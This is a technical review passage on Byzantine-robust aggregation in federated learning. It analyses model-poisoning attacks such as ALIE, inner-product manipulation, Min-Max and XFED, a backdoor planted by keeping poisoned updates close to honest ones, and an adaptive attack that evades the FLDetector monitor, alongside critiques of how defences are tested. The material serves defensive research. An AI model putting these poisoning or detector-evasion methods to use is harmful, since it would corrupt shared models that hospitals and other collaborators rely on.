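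The average score also doesn't show which members lose accuracy under a defence and which gain it. Under the weighted median, accuracy at the second-largest ISIC centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average, although every centre was honest. The unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping mostly gave less influence to members whose updates were far from the rest, whether those members were large or small. On the heart data, this member was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, and its influence fell to between 49% and 66% of an equal share. On ISIC, it was the largest centre, which had less than half of an equal share under the median and the geometric median. Accuracy at the smallest ISIC centre rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

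Robust aggregation can even score higher than averaging when there is no attack. On the heart data, the median scored 72.8% without an attack and centred clipping 73.4%, while the unweighted average scored 70.9%. The unweighted average gives Switzerland a quarter of the weight although it has only 6% of the patients, so reducing its influence probably helped. Weighting the average by patients raised its score to 74.3%, above both robust rules. The measured effect of robust aggregation on accuracy therefore depends on which average it is compared with.

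It is still worth aiming for a defence that performs almost as well as ordinary methods when there are no faults. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) sets the goal that a robust method should need no more data or time than the best ordinary method as the Byzantine share approaches zero, and fault-free runs are the right way to check this. Malkani's runs with a hospital absent also provide a useful reference level. The median's accuracy fell by almost 19 points when Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, attacked, and by 19.1 points when Cleveland was absent. The loss therefore came from Cleveland's missing data, and the median had blocked nearly all the harm from its messages.

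## Experiments with messages crafted to do harm

Two attacks published in 2019 defeated robust rules that had passed tests with random vectors. The messages in these attacks can be as small as honest ones, but they do harm because all the Byzantine workers push in the same direction, round after round. Later attacks mostly search for a more harmful direction or distance.

### A shift within the honest spread

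In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, known as ALIE after the title *A Little Is Enough*, all Byzantine workers send the same vector. For each parameter $k$, they estimate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the honest values and send $\mu_k + z\sigma_k$. They want the largest $z$ at which the crafted value still becomes the median. With 50 workers, 26 values must lie at or above the crafted one. If 24 workers are Byzantine, they supply 24 of these and need two honest workers whose values happen to lie higher. In general they need $s$ such supporters:

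$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n-s}{n}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For $n = 50$ and $f = 24$, the attackers need $s = 2$ supporters, the share is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75. For $f = 12$, as in the worked example, they need 14 supporters, the share is 0.72 and $z$ is about 0.58.

This formula, from the first version of the paper, counts supporters as a share of all workers, although only honest workers can be supporters. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, give a version with $\Phi(z) = (n-f-s)/(n-f)$, which lowers the two values to about 1.43 and 0.34. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) puts the shift for 24 workers out of 50 at about 1.5. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the formula's $z$ was ineffective in a collaboration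 between a few institutions. It uses a value slightly above 1 instead, chosen by its effect on an undefended server. A paper that tests a defence against ALIE therefore has to state the $z$ it used.

In the worked example, with $z = 0.58$, Krum would select the crafted vector in every round. The squared distance from the crafted vector to an honest message is about $1.34d$ ($d$ from the honest noise plus $0.34d$ from the shift), compared with $2d$ between two honest messages. The crafted vector also has eleven identical copies at distance zero, so it scores about $34d$, compared with $64d$ for an honest message. Krum would still select it at any $z$ up to about 1.37.

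The table shows how far Byzantine values at different distances shift each rule's output on average, in standard deviations of the honest values, when twelve of fifty workers put all their values on one side. The figures follow from the normal distribution, like those in the worked example.

| Rule | Values far beyond the honest ones | Values at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | unlimited | 0.24 |
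| Median | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Average of the 26 values nearest the median | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Krum | 0 | 1.00 |

Krum is perfectly safe in one column but the worst rule in the other. Some papers also use "trimmed mean" for the average of the values nearest the median, but the comparison with Phocas showed that this rule and the usual trimmed mean have different weaknesses.

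Baruch and colleagues used the version that averages the values nearest the median. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, about a fifth of 51 workers sent crafted vectors with $z = 1$. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The accuracy losses they report must be percentages of that figure, since Krum could not have lost 66 percentage points from 59.6%.

| Rule | Relative loss | Accuracy left, approximately |
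|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Average of values nearest the median | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The order matches the calculated shifts. Krum's result also agrees with the 20.9% reached in a separate run, in which *every* worker shifted its values by one standard deviation and the server took the plain average. The two results should be about the same if Krum returned the crafted vector in nearly every round. Bulyan did worse than its second stage alone because its first stage, which uses Krum, lets the crafted vectors through and discards honest ones, so crafted vectors can make up nearly half of what the second stage receives.

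Plain averaging did best, but that doesn't make it a defence. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker unsure of the aggregation rule could have one of its workers send a huge vector, in case the server averages, and use the rest for ALIE.

The same paper describes a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The Byzantine workers trained a model with the backdoor, then kept its parameters within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On MNIST, with 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of images with a bright square in one corner under all three robust rules. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point, so each defence would have passed a test that measured only accuracy.

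ALIE works because its shifts add up over the rounds. Özfatura and colleagues measured how closely the shifts of consecutive rounds align on CIFAR-10 and found an average cosine of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the sign of the shift in every second round, the messages were as large and as hard to detect as before, but training with the trimmed mean converged normally. This is direct evidence that errors that cancel over the rounds do far less harm than equally large errors that don't.

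The attackers need to control a substantial minority of the workers and estimate the honest mean and spread. If all workers draw from the same data, the attackers can make that estimate from their own honest gradients. A conference referee noted that the paper by Baruch and colleagues did not say whether the twelve workers in the experiments had been limited to their own data. Another referee asked whether the paper's main point was a tautology, since the defences fail only outside the assumptions of their theorems. This objection is a fair defence of the theorems, but not of experiments on neural networks whose gradients are too noisy to meet those assumptions.

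### Close to the gradient and pointing the wrong way

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, start from what gradient descent needs. For the loss to fall, the aggregate must point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient $g$, so their inner product must not be negative:

$$\langle g,\, \mathbb{E}[F(v_1,\dots,v_n)] \rangle \ge 0$$

Most robustness proofs limit only the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. When the gradient is small, an aggregate within that limit can still point in the wrong direction. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker and is only 0.2 from the honest average, but it has the wrong sign.

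Their theorem for the median covers the worst case, in which honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by one. The attackers can make the inner product negative if every entry of the gradient satisfies

$$|g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the honest standard deviation of each parameter. In the proof, the attackers place all their values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite to the gradient, so the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the condition is that each entry is below 0.29 standard deviations. With normal noise, the smallest of 13 honest values lies about 1.67 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the attack would also succeed against much larger gradients. It gets easier as training proceeds and the gradient shrinks.

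In the practical version, called inner-product manipulation (IPM), every Byzantine worker sends $-\epsilon \bar{v}$, the honest average reversed and multiplied by $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ is suited to attacking Krum because the identical vectors form a cluster near the honest messages. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem for Krum applies only if there are more than 884 honest workers and other conditions hold, so the evidence that Krum is vulnerable in small systems comes from experiments.

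Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and started the attack after the network had made progress. They repeated each run ten times.

| Rule | Byzantine workers | Failed or stalled at | Withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | $\epsilon = 0,\ 0.1,\ 10$ | $\epsilon = -10$ |
| Krum | 11 | $\epsilon = 0.1,\ 0.5,\ 1$ | $\epsilon = 10$ |

Small reversed vectors broke both the median and Krum, while large ones broke only the median. At $\epsilon = 0$, the Byzantine workers sent only zeros, and the median stopped making progress. Setting $\epsilon = -10$ gives a large vector in the *correct* direction.

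These results explain why two defences succeeded in earlier tests. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against reversed gradients, but scaled them up so much that Krum rejected them. Yin and colleagues had tested the median against flipped labels, which Xie and colleagues think probably produced Byzantine values on both sides of the honest ones.

The length that counts as small depends on the noise. In the noisy worked example, with twelve Byzantine workers out of fifty, Krum would accept the reversed vector for any $\epsilon$ up to about 12. The 2019 experiment also used nearly the largest number of Byzantine workers each rule allows, so it provides little evidence about systems with only a few.

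IPM can even be a weak test. Under plain averaging, the expected update is

$$\left(1 - \frac{f}{n}(1+\epsilon)\right)\bar{v}$$

With twelve of fifty workers Byzantine and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the averaged update keeps its direction and 74% of its length. It reverses only if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 3.2. Several later papers use $\epsilon = 0.1$, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* acknowledges that the arithmetic mean can handle IPM at this setting, so a defence that barely differs from averaging would pass the test.

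### Searching for the most harmful message

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes ALIE and IPM in the same form, as the honest average plus a multiple of an attack vector. This vector is the negated standard deviation for ALIE and the negated average for IPM. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can try several multiples and use the most damaging one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) does this for ALIE with six multiples between −2 and 2, choosing in every round the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average. The library by González and colleagues offers optimised versions of both attacks.

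Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, built separate attacks for separate rules. For each parameter, let $s_j$ be 1 if the parameter would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attackers look for the messages that maximise

$$\sum_j s_j (w_j - w'_j)$$

where $w$ is the new model without the attack and $w'$ the model with it. They thus try to push every parameter against its natural movement.

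Against Krum, the attackers take the current model, move every parameter by $\lambda$ in the harmful direction and check whether Krum would select the result. If not, they halve $\lambda$ and try again. The other Byzantine workers send almost identical models to support the first. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the exact solution is to send values beyond the most extreme honest value on the harmful side. Fang and colleagues keep them only slightly beyond it so that they don't stand out.

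An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest model, while one with partial knowledge sees only the models the compromised workers would have sent if they were honest, and treats those as a sample of the honest models. In a test of the trimmed mean on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them compromised, an attacker with partial knowledge correctly guessed the direction in which 76% of the parameters would have moved without the attack.

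The experiments also included random vectors and flipped labels, so these can be compared directly with the crafted messages. The table gives the error rates of neural networks, averaged over 50 trials, on MNIST and on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer.

| Data and rule | No attack | Random | Flipped labels | Crafted, partial knowledge | Crafted, full knowledge |
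|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 30% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 25% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 20% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

On MNIST, the crafted attack multiplied Krum's error rate by about seven, while the random attack made all three rules look robust. The random attack was especially mild because Fang and colleagues fitted its distribution to the models that the workers would have sent without an attack, so a random message was, on average, about as useful as an honest one.

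Fang and colleagues report that the training error kept falling until convergence during the attack, so a server that rolls back after an unusual rise in that error would not have detected the attack.

A vulnerable aggregation rule can appear unharmed when tested with the wrong attack. In tests with a simple linear classifier on MNIST, Fang and colleagues ran the partial-knowledge attack designed for one aggregation rule against other rules.

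| Attack designed for | Error with Krum | Error with trimmed mean | Error with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

The attack on the trimmed mean doubled that rule's error and left Krum's unchanged. A researcher who tried only this attack would rank Krum first, although Krum was by far the easiest of the three rules to break.

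In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr present two attacks that don't require knowing the aggregation rule, though the attacker still needs the honest messages or an estimate of them. Min-Max moves the crafted vector as far as possible in a chosen harmful direction while keeping its greatest distance from any honest message no larger than the greatest distance between two honest messages. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. They report accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times as large as those from earlier attacks.

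In the worked example, two honest messages lie about 141 apart, so this limit allows a crafted vector to lie about 100 from the honest average. The gradient has length 10, so a vector shifted that far in the opposite direction has a component of −90 along the gradient. Twelve such vectors give the average of all fifty messages a component of −14, so even plain averaging takes a step that increases the loss. Krum would select one of the crafted vectors, and its output would have a component of −90.

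These attacks fix a direction and search for a distance. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) instead predicts the next honest model from past ones, then fine-tunes the prediction to perform badly with as little change as possible. HiDRA, described above, exploits the way practical versions of the strong rules split vectors into chunks.

### Attacks that use earlier rounds

Defences that use information from past rounds were a response to ALIE and IPM. Workers can send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient. If the average keeps 90% of its old value in each round and the noise is independent, the standard deviation of honest messages falls to about 23% of what it was, and an attack that stays within their spread must shrink too. Centred clipping then pulls any message that is too far from the previous aggregate closer to it.

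Özfatura and colleagues showed that the previous aggregate is also a good place for an attacker to hide. ALIE and IPM build their messages around the *current* honest average, which can lie far from the point around which the server clips. Part of the permitted distance is then wasted on the gap between the two. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation or ROP, avoids this:

1. The attackers work out the previous aggregate from the last two models the server broadcast and the learning rate.
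2. They take a fixed vector and remove the part of it that points along the previous aggregate, the current honest average or a mixture of both. What remains is at right angles to the direction of training.
3. They add this remainder to the previous aggregate, at a distance within the clipping radius.

The server does not shorten the message, because clipping depends only on distance, not direction. If the attack succeeds, it also displaces the next round's reference point. Momentum helps the attackers because it keeps the direction of training stable, and therefore their own direction too.

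The crafted messages can look more normal than honest ones. In one CIFAR-10 setting with momentum, the average honest update had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the previous aggregate, while the Byzantine update had 0.77. Özfatura and colleagues report that the attack reduced test accuracy by up to 33%, and say it also works against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. It assumes the attacker can compute the honest workers' momentum. They propose clipping the workers' messages in successive groups, each around a different reference point, so that attackers can't predict the reference.

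*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks, including ALIE, for coordinating the Byzantine workers within a round but not across rounds. The cosine of 0.94 shows that ALIE's shifts were consistent over time, though not by design. The criticism better fits the attack by Fang and colleagues, which recalculates the most harmful direction in every round.

### Networks without a server

In a network, a Byzantine node can send different models to different neighbours. The Dissensus attack of He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) uses this to push honest nodes away from their neighbours so that they fail to agree. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) combines it with ALIE, IPM and sign flipping in its tests. Before choosing what to send to a node, the attackers see all the honest models it has received in the current round and know its aggregation rule. The defence averages each model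 with the models closest to it and then applies the trimmed mean.

None of these tests included BRIDGE, but the attacks on the trimmed mean are relevant to it because BRIDGE screens neighbours' values by rank in the same way. Suppose a node in a ten-node network has nine neighbours, one of them Byzantine. If the Byzantine neighbour always sends a value slightly above all the honest ones, BRIDGE deletes that value and the lowest honest one. If the honest values are normally distributed, the average of the rest is then too high by about 0.18 honest standard deviations. A random value far outside the honest range causes a shift of the same size, but not always in the same direction.

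The shift is small in absolute terms when honest nodes nearly agree. It grows with the differences between their models, which come from noisy gradients or different data. Dissensus could enlarge those differences, especially in a sparse network, where agreement spreads slowly. BRIDGE's theorem rules out lasting disagreement, but only under assumptions that its neural-network test did not meet. An experiment would be needed to show whether a consistent one-sided attack would lower the neural network's accuracy by one point or thirty.

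### When honest workers differ

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that common defences assume Byzantine messages differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other. This assumption fails when workers hold very different data, and an attacker may then be able to do harm just by copying honest messages. In the Mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced alongside bucketing, all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker.

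For example, suppose 20 of 38 honest workers send 1 and the other 18 send −1, so the honest average is about 0.05. If twelve Byzantine workers copy one of the −1s, the median and Krum both return −1 and the trimmed mean returns −0.38. No outlier test could identify the Byzantine workers, because each of their messages is identical to an honest one.

Experiments confirm that uneven data makes the older attacks stronger. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, recalibrates ALIE and IPM to the larger spread of honest messages, after which they often do more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum. An ALIE test may therefore be much too mild if its $z$ is copied from a paper that used evenly divided data.

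*ProDiGy* (2025) proposes a defence and compares it with others on CIFAR-10, using ten clients, three of them malicious. With evenly divided data, momentum and averaging with nearest neighbours made the defences considerably more robust. With very uneven data, neither helped consistently, and the worst-case accuracy of the other defences was often about 10%, no better than guessing. The proposed defence did best, but because the comparison comes from the paper that proposes it, the failures of the other defences are more informative than the size of its lead.

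### An attack without collusion

Most of these attacks assume that the Byzantine workers share information, at least to agree on a common vector. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that assumption. Each compromised client has access only to its own data and code and the global models that the server broadcasts. It has no information about the aggregation rule and never communicates with another client. The compromised clients all run the same malicious program, so their attacks have the same goal.

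The client first computes its honest update $\phi$ and then sends

$$\phi - \mu \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

The distance $\mu$ is the length of a vector with one entry for each parameter of the global model. Each entry is the parameter's median change from round to round plus four times the typical deviation from that median. The idea is that, after enough rounds, honest clients differ from each other by about as much as successive global models do.

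The paper's formulas define an update as the client's whole new model. If the code does the same, the attack shrinks the model towards zero, and independent clients push in nearly the same direction without needing to communicate, because they all start from the global model that the server broadcasts.

Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with other attacks on six datasets. The table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for plain averaging and five of the nine defences, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. MPAF and PoisonedFL use fake clients, and MPAF sends a magnified difference between the current model and a random one. FLAME was originally a defence against backdoors. FLTrust compares each update with a gradient that the server computes on a small trusted dataset.

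| Defence | Accuracy without attack | ALIE | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | not tested | 28.4 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
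| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | not tested | 7.7 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

Each of the five defences other than averaging has a different worst attack. PoisonedFL did the most damage to the median and the least to Multi-Krum. Testing Multi-Krum with PoisonedFL alone would show a loss of 3.5 points, whereas ALIE causes a loss of 22.4 points.

Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats existing attacks in almost all cases. On CIFAR-10 it was the strongest attack against FLAME and the four defences not shown in the table, and it tied with MPAF against plain averaging, but other attacks did more damage to the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FLTrust. More importantly, XFED came within about a point of the strongest attack on the trimmed mean and on Multi-Krum, despite using far less information. On MNIST, the older median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum rules lost between 12 and 15 points under XFED,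 while the newer FLAME and SignGuard defences lost about 80.

FLTrust lost less than ten points under every attack in its row. None of these attacks exploited its reference gradient, so one that did might cause a larger loss. Mouri and colleagues object that a server holding its own training data violates a basic principle of federated learning.

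## Surveys and re-tests of published defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) examined how 50 papers tested the defences they proposed for federated learning. The papers include those on Krum, Bulyan, bucketing and the rules of Yin and colleagues, and several on backdoor defences. Khan and colleagues call the papers "top-tier" but give no search procedure or rule for inclusion, so their percentages may not hold for the whole field.

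### Fifty papers and six pitfalls

They identify six habits that can make a test misleading.

| Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | about 30% rely on MNIST | The model may stay accurate even with a poor defence |
| Identically distributed data | about 50% | Honest messages lie close together, so bad ones stand out |
| Slow training | about 40% use FedSGD | The attacker has more rounds in which to do harm |
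| Small systems | only 24% test large populations of devices | The test assumes a share of Byzantine workers that few attackers could reach |
| Simple attacks | about 40% | The defence never meets a message designed to get past it |
| One overall accuracy figure | only 4% report results for individual workers | Losses for some workers or classes stay hidden |

Slow training and an implausibly large share of Byzantine workers make a defence look worse than it is, so correcting all six would not always lower its score.

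An appendix classifies every paper, so readers can check the percentages. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers use MNIST alone, but the appendix lists six such papers (12%) and 35 that use MNIST at all (70%). For identically distributed data, the count is 22 papers (44%). The 40% given for simple attacks matches the appendix, where 20 papers, leaving backdoors aside, test only random vectors, flipped signs, flipped labels and similar attacks.

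The appendix lists only four papers as testing against Gaussian vectors alone, and two of those entries are wrong. Yin and colleagues flipped labels, and the conference paper on Krum also used an omniscient attacker. The appendix also lists Xie and colleagues as testing against ALIE in 2018, a year before that attack appeared. Errors of this size could change a percentage by a few points, but they would not change the finding that a large minority of the papers used only simple attacks.

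A count like this measures the evidence that researchers offered for their defences. It does not measure how those defences would have fared under a stronger attack, and a rule that its inventors tested only with noise may still have a useful proof. The count also does not show that all the researchers were careless, because at least three of the 20 papers date from 2016 to 2018, before ALIE and the attacks of Fang and colleagues existed.

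*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reaches a similar judgement without counting. It describes aggregation rules as typically tailored to specific threat models or based on oversimplified set-ups that ignore differences between workers' data. It also notes that, according to some recent studies, the severity of Byzantine attacks has been overstated.

### Attack, dataset and training algorithm

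Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences to learn how much the pitfalls matter. Usually 20% of the workers were Byzantine, and the attackers knew the aggregation rule and, in most runs, every honest update. The team tested the trimmed mean against the attack of Fang and colleagues and a stronger one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also helped write the survey.

Under Fang and colleagues' attack, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the rule withstands a crafted attack.

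The MNIST result depends on the training algorithm as well as the dataset. With FedAvg, the model reached 98% accuracy within 50 rounds, and another passage of the paper gives its accuracy under attack as 96%. With FedSGD over 2,000 rounds, the same attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. Khan and colleagues explain that FedAvg's faster convergence leaves the attacker less time. This fits the earlier calculation in which a small one-sided shift caused harm by adding up over many rounds, since the FedSGD run had 40 times as many rounds as the FedAvg run.

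The datasets are similarly hard to compare, because the CIFAR-10 runs also used a different, deeper neural network. When CIFAR-10 was tested with another network, AlexNet, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 42.7%, a loss of 28 points, compared with 50 for the first network. The gap between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results is too large to ignore, but it can't be attributed to the images alone.

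Khan and colleagues separate the causes better in a set of runs on Fashion-MNIST, where they divided the data among workers in two ways. The first, from Fang and colleagues, sorts workers into one group per class and gives each group extra images of its class, so workers within a group have much the same data. The second draws each worker's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, so workers have very different mixes and amounts of data. A lower Dirichlet parameter makes the data more uneven. Khan and colleagues find that the second method produces data more like real federated datasets.

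| Division of the data | No attack | Attack of Fang and colleagues | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, almost even | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, very uneven | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy by 2 points without an attack and by 21 points under attack. Uneven data and a crafted attack together therefore do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. With the parameter at 0.1, the stronger attack lowered accuracy by another 8 points, to 51%. In this experiment, how the data was divided mattered more than which of the two crafted attacks was used.

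Khan and colleagues report no runs of the trimmed mean against random vectors in this set-up, so their re-test shows that the rule is vulnerable, but not how much of the vulnerability a weak test would have missed. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST comparison, which fills part of this gap, random vectors barely changed the trimmed mean's error, while a crafted attack more than tripled it.

The choice of accuracy measure can also hide damage. Khan and colleagues repeated the AlexNet test after removing 90% of the training images from every class but one. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, up from 42.7% on balanced data, but accuracy averaged over classes was only 27%. The attack did less harm to the large class, which dominated the overall figure.

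### FLDetector and FedRecover

FLDetector, another of the re-tested defences, tries to identify and remove Byzantine workers. It predicts each worker's next update from earlier rounds and measures how much the actual update differs from the prediction. After several rounds, it sorts the workers into groups and removes the group with the larger differences.

Khan and colleagues first made the task slightly harder by adding noise to the images or labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector still found every Byzantine worker and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters where each worker holds one person's writing, it found no Byzantine workers. Khan and colleagues say this is because honest updates on FEMNIST differ so much from one another that a malicious one does not stand out.

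They then designed an adaptive attack, in which the Byzantine workers send updates close to those the detector predicts. The table gives the proportion of Byzantine workers that FLDetector missed over four tests, in which they made up 5% to 20% of all workers.

| Dataset | Missed with FedSGD | Missed with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80–100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30–60% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0–35% | 67–100% |
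| FEMNIST | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, detection fell from perfect to almost useless, probably because the attack changed. On FEMNIST, detection had already failed without the adaptive attack. FedAvg had protected the trimmed mean but made FLDetector miss more attackers, so no single training algorithm gives every defence a fair test. With FedSGD, FLDetector caught more attackers on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but also wrongly flagged many honest workers, including 52% to 62% of them on Fashion-MNIST.

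These are detection rates, and Khan and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy after this attack. The experiment refutes the claim that FLDetector reliably finds Byzantine workers, but it does not show how much the attack harms the model. The damage may be limited because the attacker has to stay close to the detector's prediction. Similarly, the small random vectors that passed Krum's distance test barely changed an average.

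FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server keeps every update from the original training, drops the workers it has identified as Byzantine and trains again. To reduce the load on honest workers, it estimates most of their new updates from the stored ones and requests exact updates only occasionally.

On MNIST, FedRecover restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack, which had lowered it from 92% to 80%, by bringing it back to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below the level before the attack. In these tests, the server knew exactly which workers were Byzantine. When Khan and colleagues set the detector to miss 30% of the Byzantine workers and wrongly remove 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover reached only 67% on FEMNIST, compared with 82% without an attack.

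They also compared FedRecover with the much simpler procedure of discarding the model and training a new one with the honest workers. When both methods could request the same number of exact updates, FedRecover reached about 76% in one test and training from scratch reached about 80%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, both methods recovered fully. As with BRIDGE, comparing the defence with a simpler method changes how impressive it looks.

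### Many attacks on many defences

Re-testing one defence at a time does not show whether the ranking of defences changes with the attack. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, testing 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each combination with evenly and unevenly distributed data and with two training algorithms, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks manipulate the workers' messages directly, and one of those eight sends Gaussian random vectors.

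Their results seem to contradict the claim that random vectors make a weak test. On average across all defences, the Gaussian attack was the second weakest of the eight attacks on MNIST but the strongest on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average accuracy across defences for the FedSGD runs.

| Data | No attack | Gaussian | ALIE | Fang and colleagues | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 96.9% | 58.0% | 88.7% | 67.6% | 87.9% |
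| MNIST, uneven | 93.7% | 66.2% | 31.6% | 45.9% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, even | 74.7% | 52.1% | 74.4% | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 63.0% | 42.8% | 57.7% | 29.1% | 50.6% |

Average accuracy over a set of defences can hide large differences between them. Suppose an attack reduces a third of the defences to 10%, the level of guessing, and leaves the rest unaffected at 74.7%. The average is then 53%, close to what the Gaussian attack produced on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data. The actual results were probably split in a similar way, since the comparison includes plain averaging and several methods without a robust statistic, and Zhang and colleagues write that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median can mitigate the Gaussian attack effectively. Crafted attacks spread their damage across more defences, so their averages can look milder.

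The strength of ALIE also varied with the set-up. The MNIST runs appear to have used 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, and the CIFAR-10 runs 4 out of 20. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the attackers shift their values by 1.43 standard deviations on MNIST but by only 0.16 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's poor performance on CIFAR-10 to a strength setting that was too small. The nine-fold difference in the shift could explain much of it, so these results do not show that ALIE is a weak attack on colour photographs. Recalibrating the attack to the data, as *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* does, would make such comparisons fairer.

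With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, the guarantees of some rules also do not hold, since Krum would need 51 workers in total and Bulyan 99. This may partly explain why plain averaging (62.4%) did better than Krum (58.4%), the trimmed mean (59.1%) and Bulyan (56.4%) on average over the eight attacks on MNIST.

In a smaller MNIST experiment by the same group, raising the share of Byzantine workers from 10% to 48% lowered average accuracy by 15% under the Gaussian attack, 35% under sign flipping and 31% under the attack of Fang and colleagues. The earlier calculations for robust rules would predict the smaller drop under the Gaussian attack, which sends random vectors.

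Zhang and colleagues report each attack's average over the defences and each defence's average over the attacks, but not the result for every combination, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the best defence against Gaussian vectors is also the best against crafted ones.

### When the ranking changes

A smaller experiment in *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) answers that question for one set-up. It trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, three of them Byzantine, and unevenly divided data. The table gives average final accuracy over five runs.

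| Rule | Gaussian vectors | Flipped signs | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4% | 55.1% | 68.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 47.2% | 59.0% |
| Median | 71.3% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% | 55.2% | 38.7% |
| Geometric median | 72.6% | 60.2% | 60.9% |
| FedTether, fixed version | 72.4% | 60.0% | 68.5% |

Multi-Krum ties for first place under Gaussian vectors, where plain averaging comes last. Under ALIE, plain averaging is a close second and Multi-Krum comes last, 29 points behind it. Someone choosing between these two rules on the Gaussian test would therefore choose the one that does worse under ALIE.

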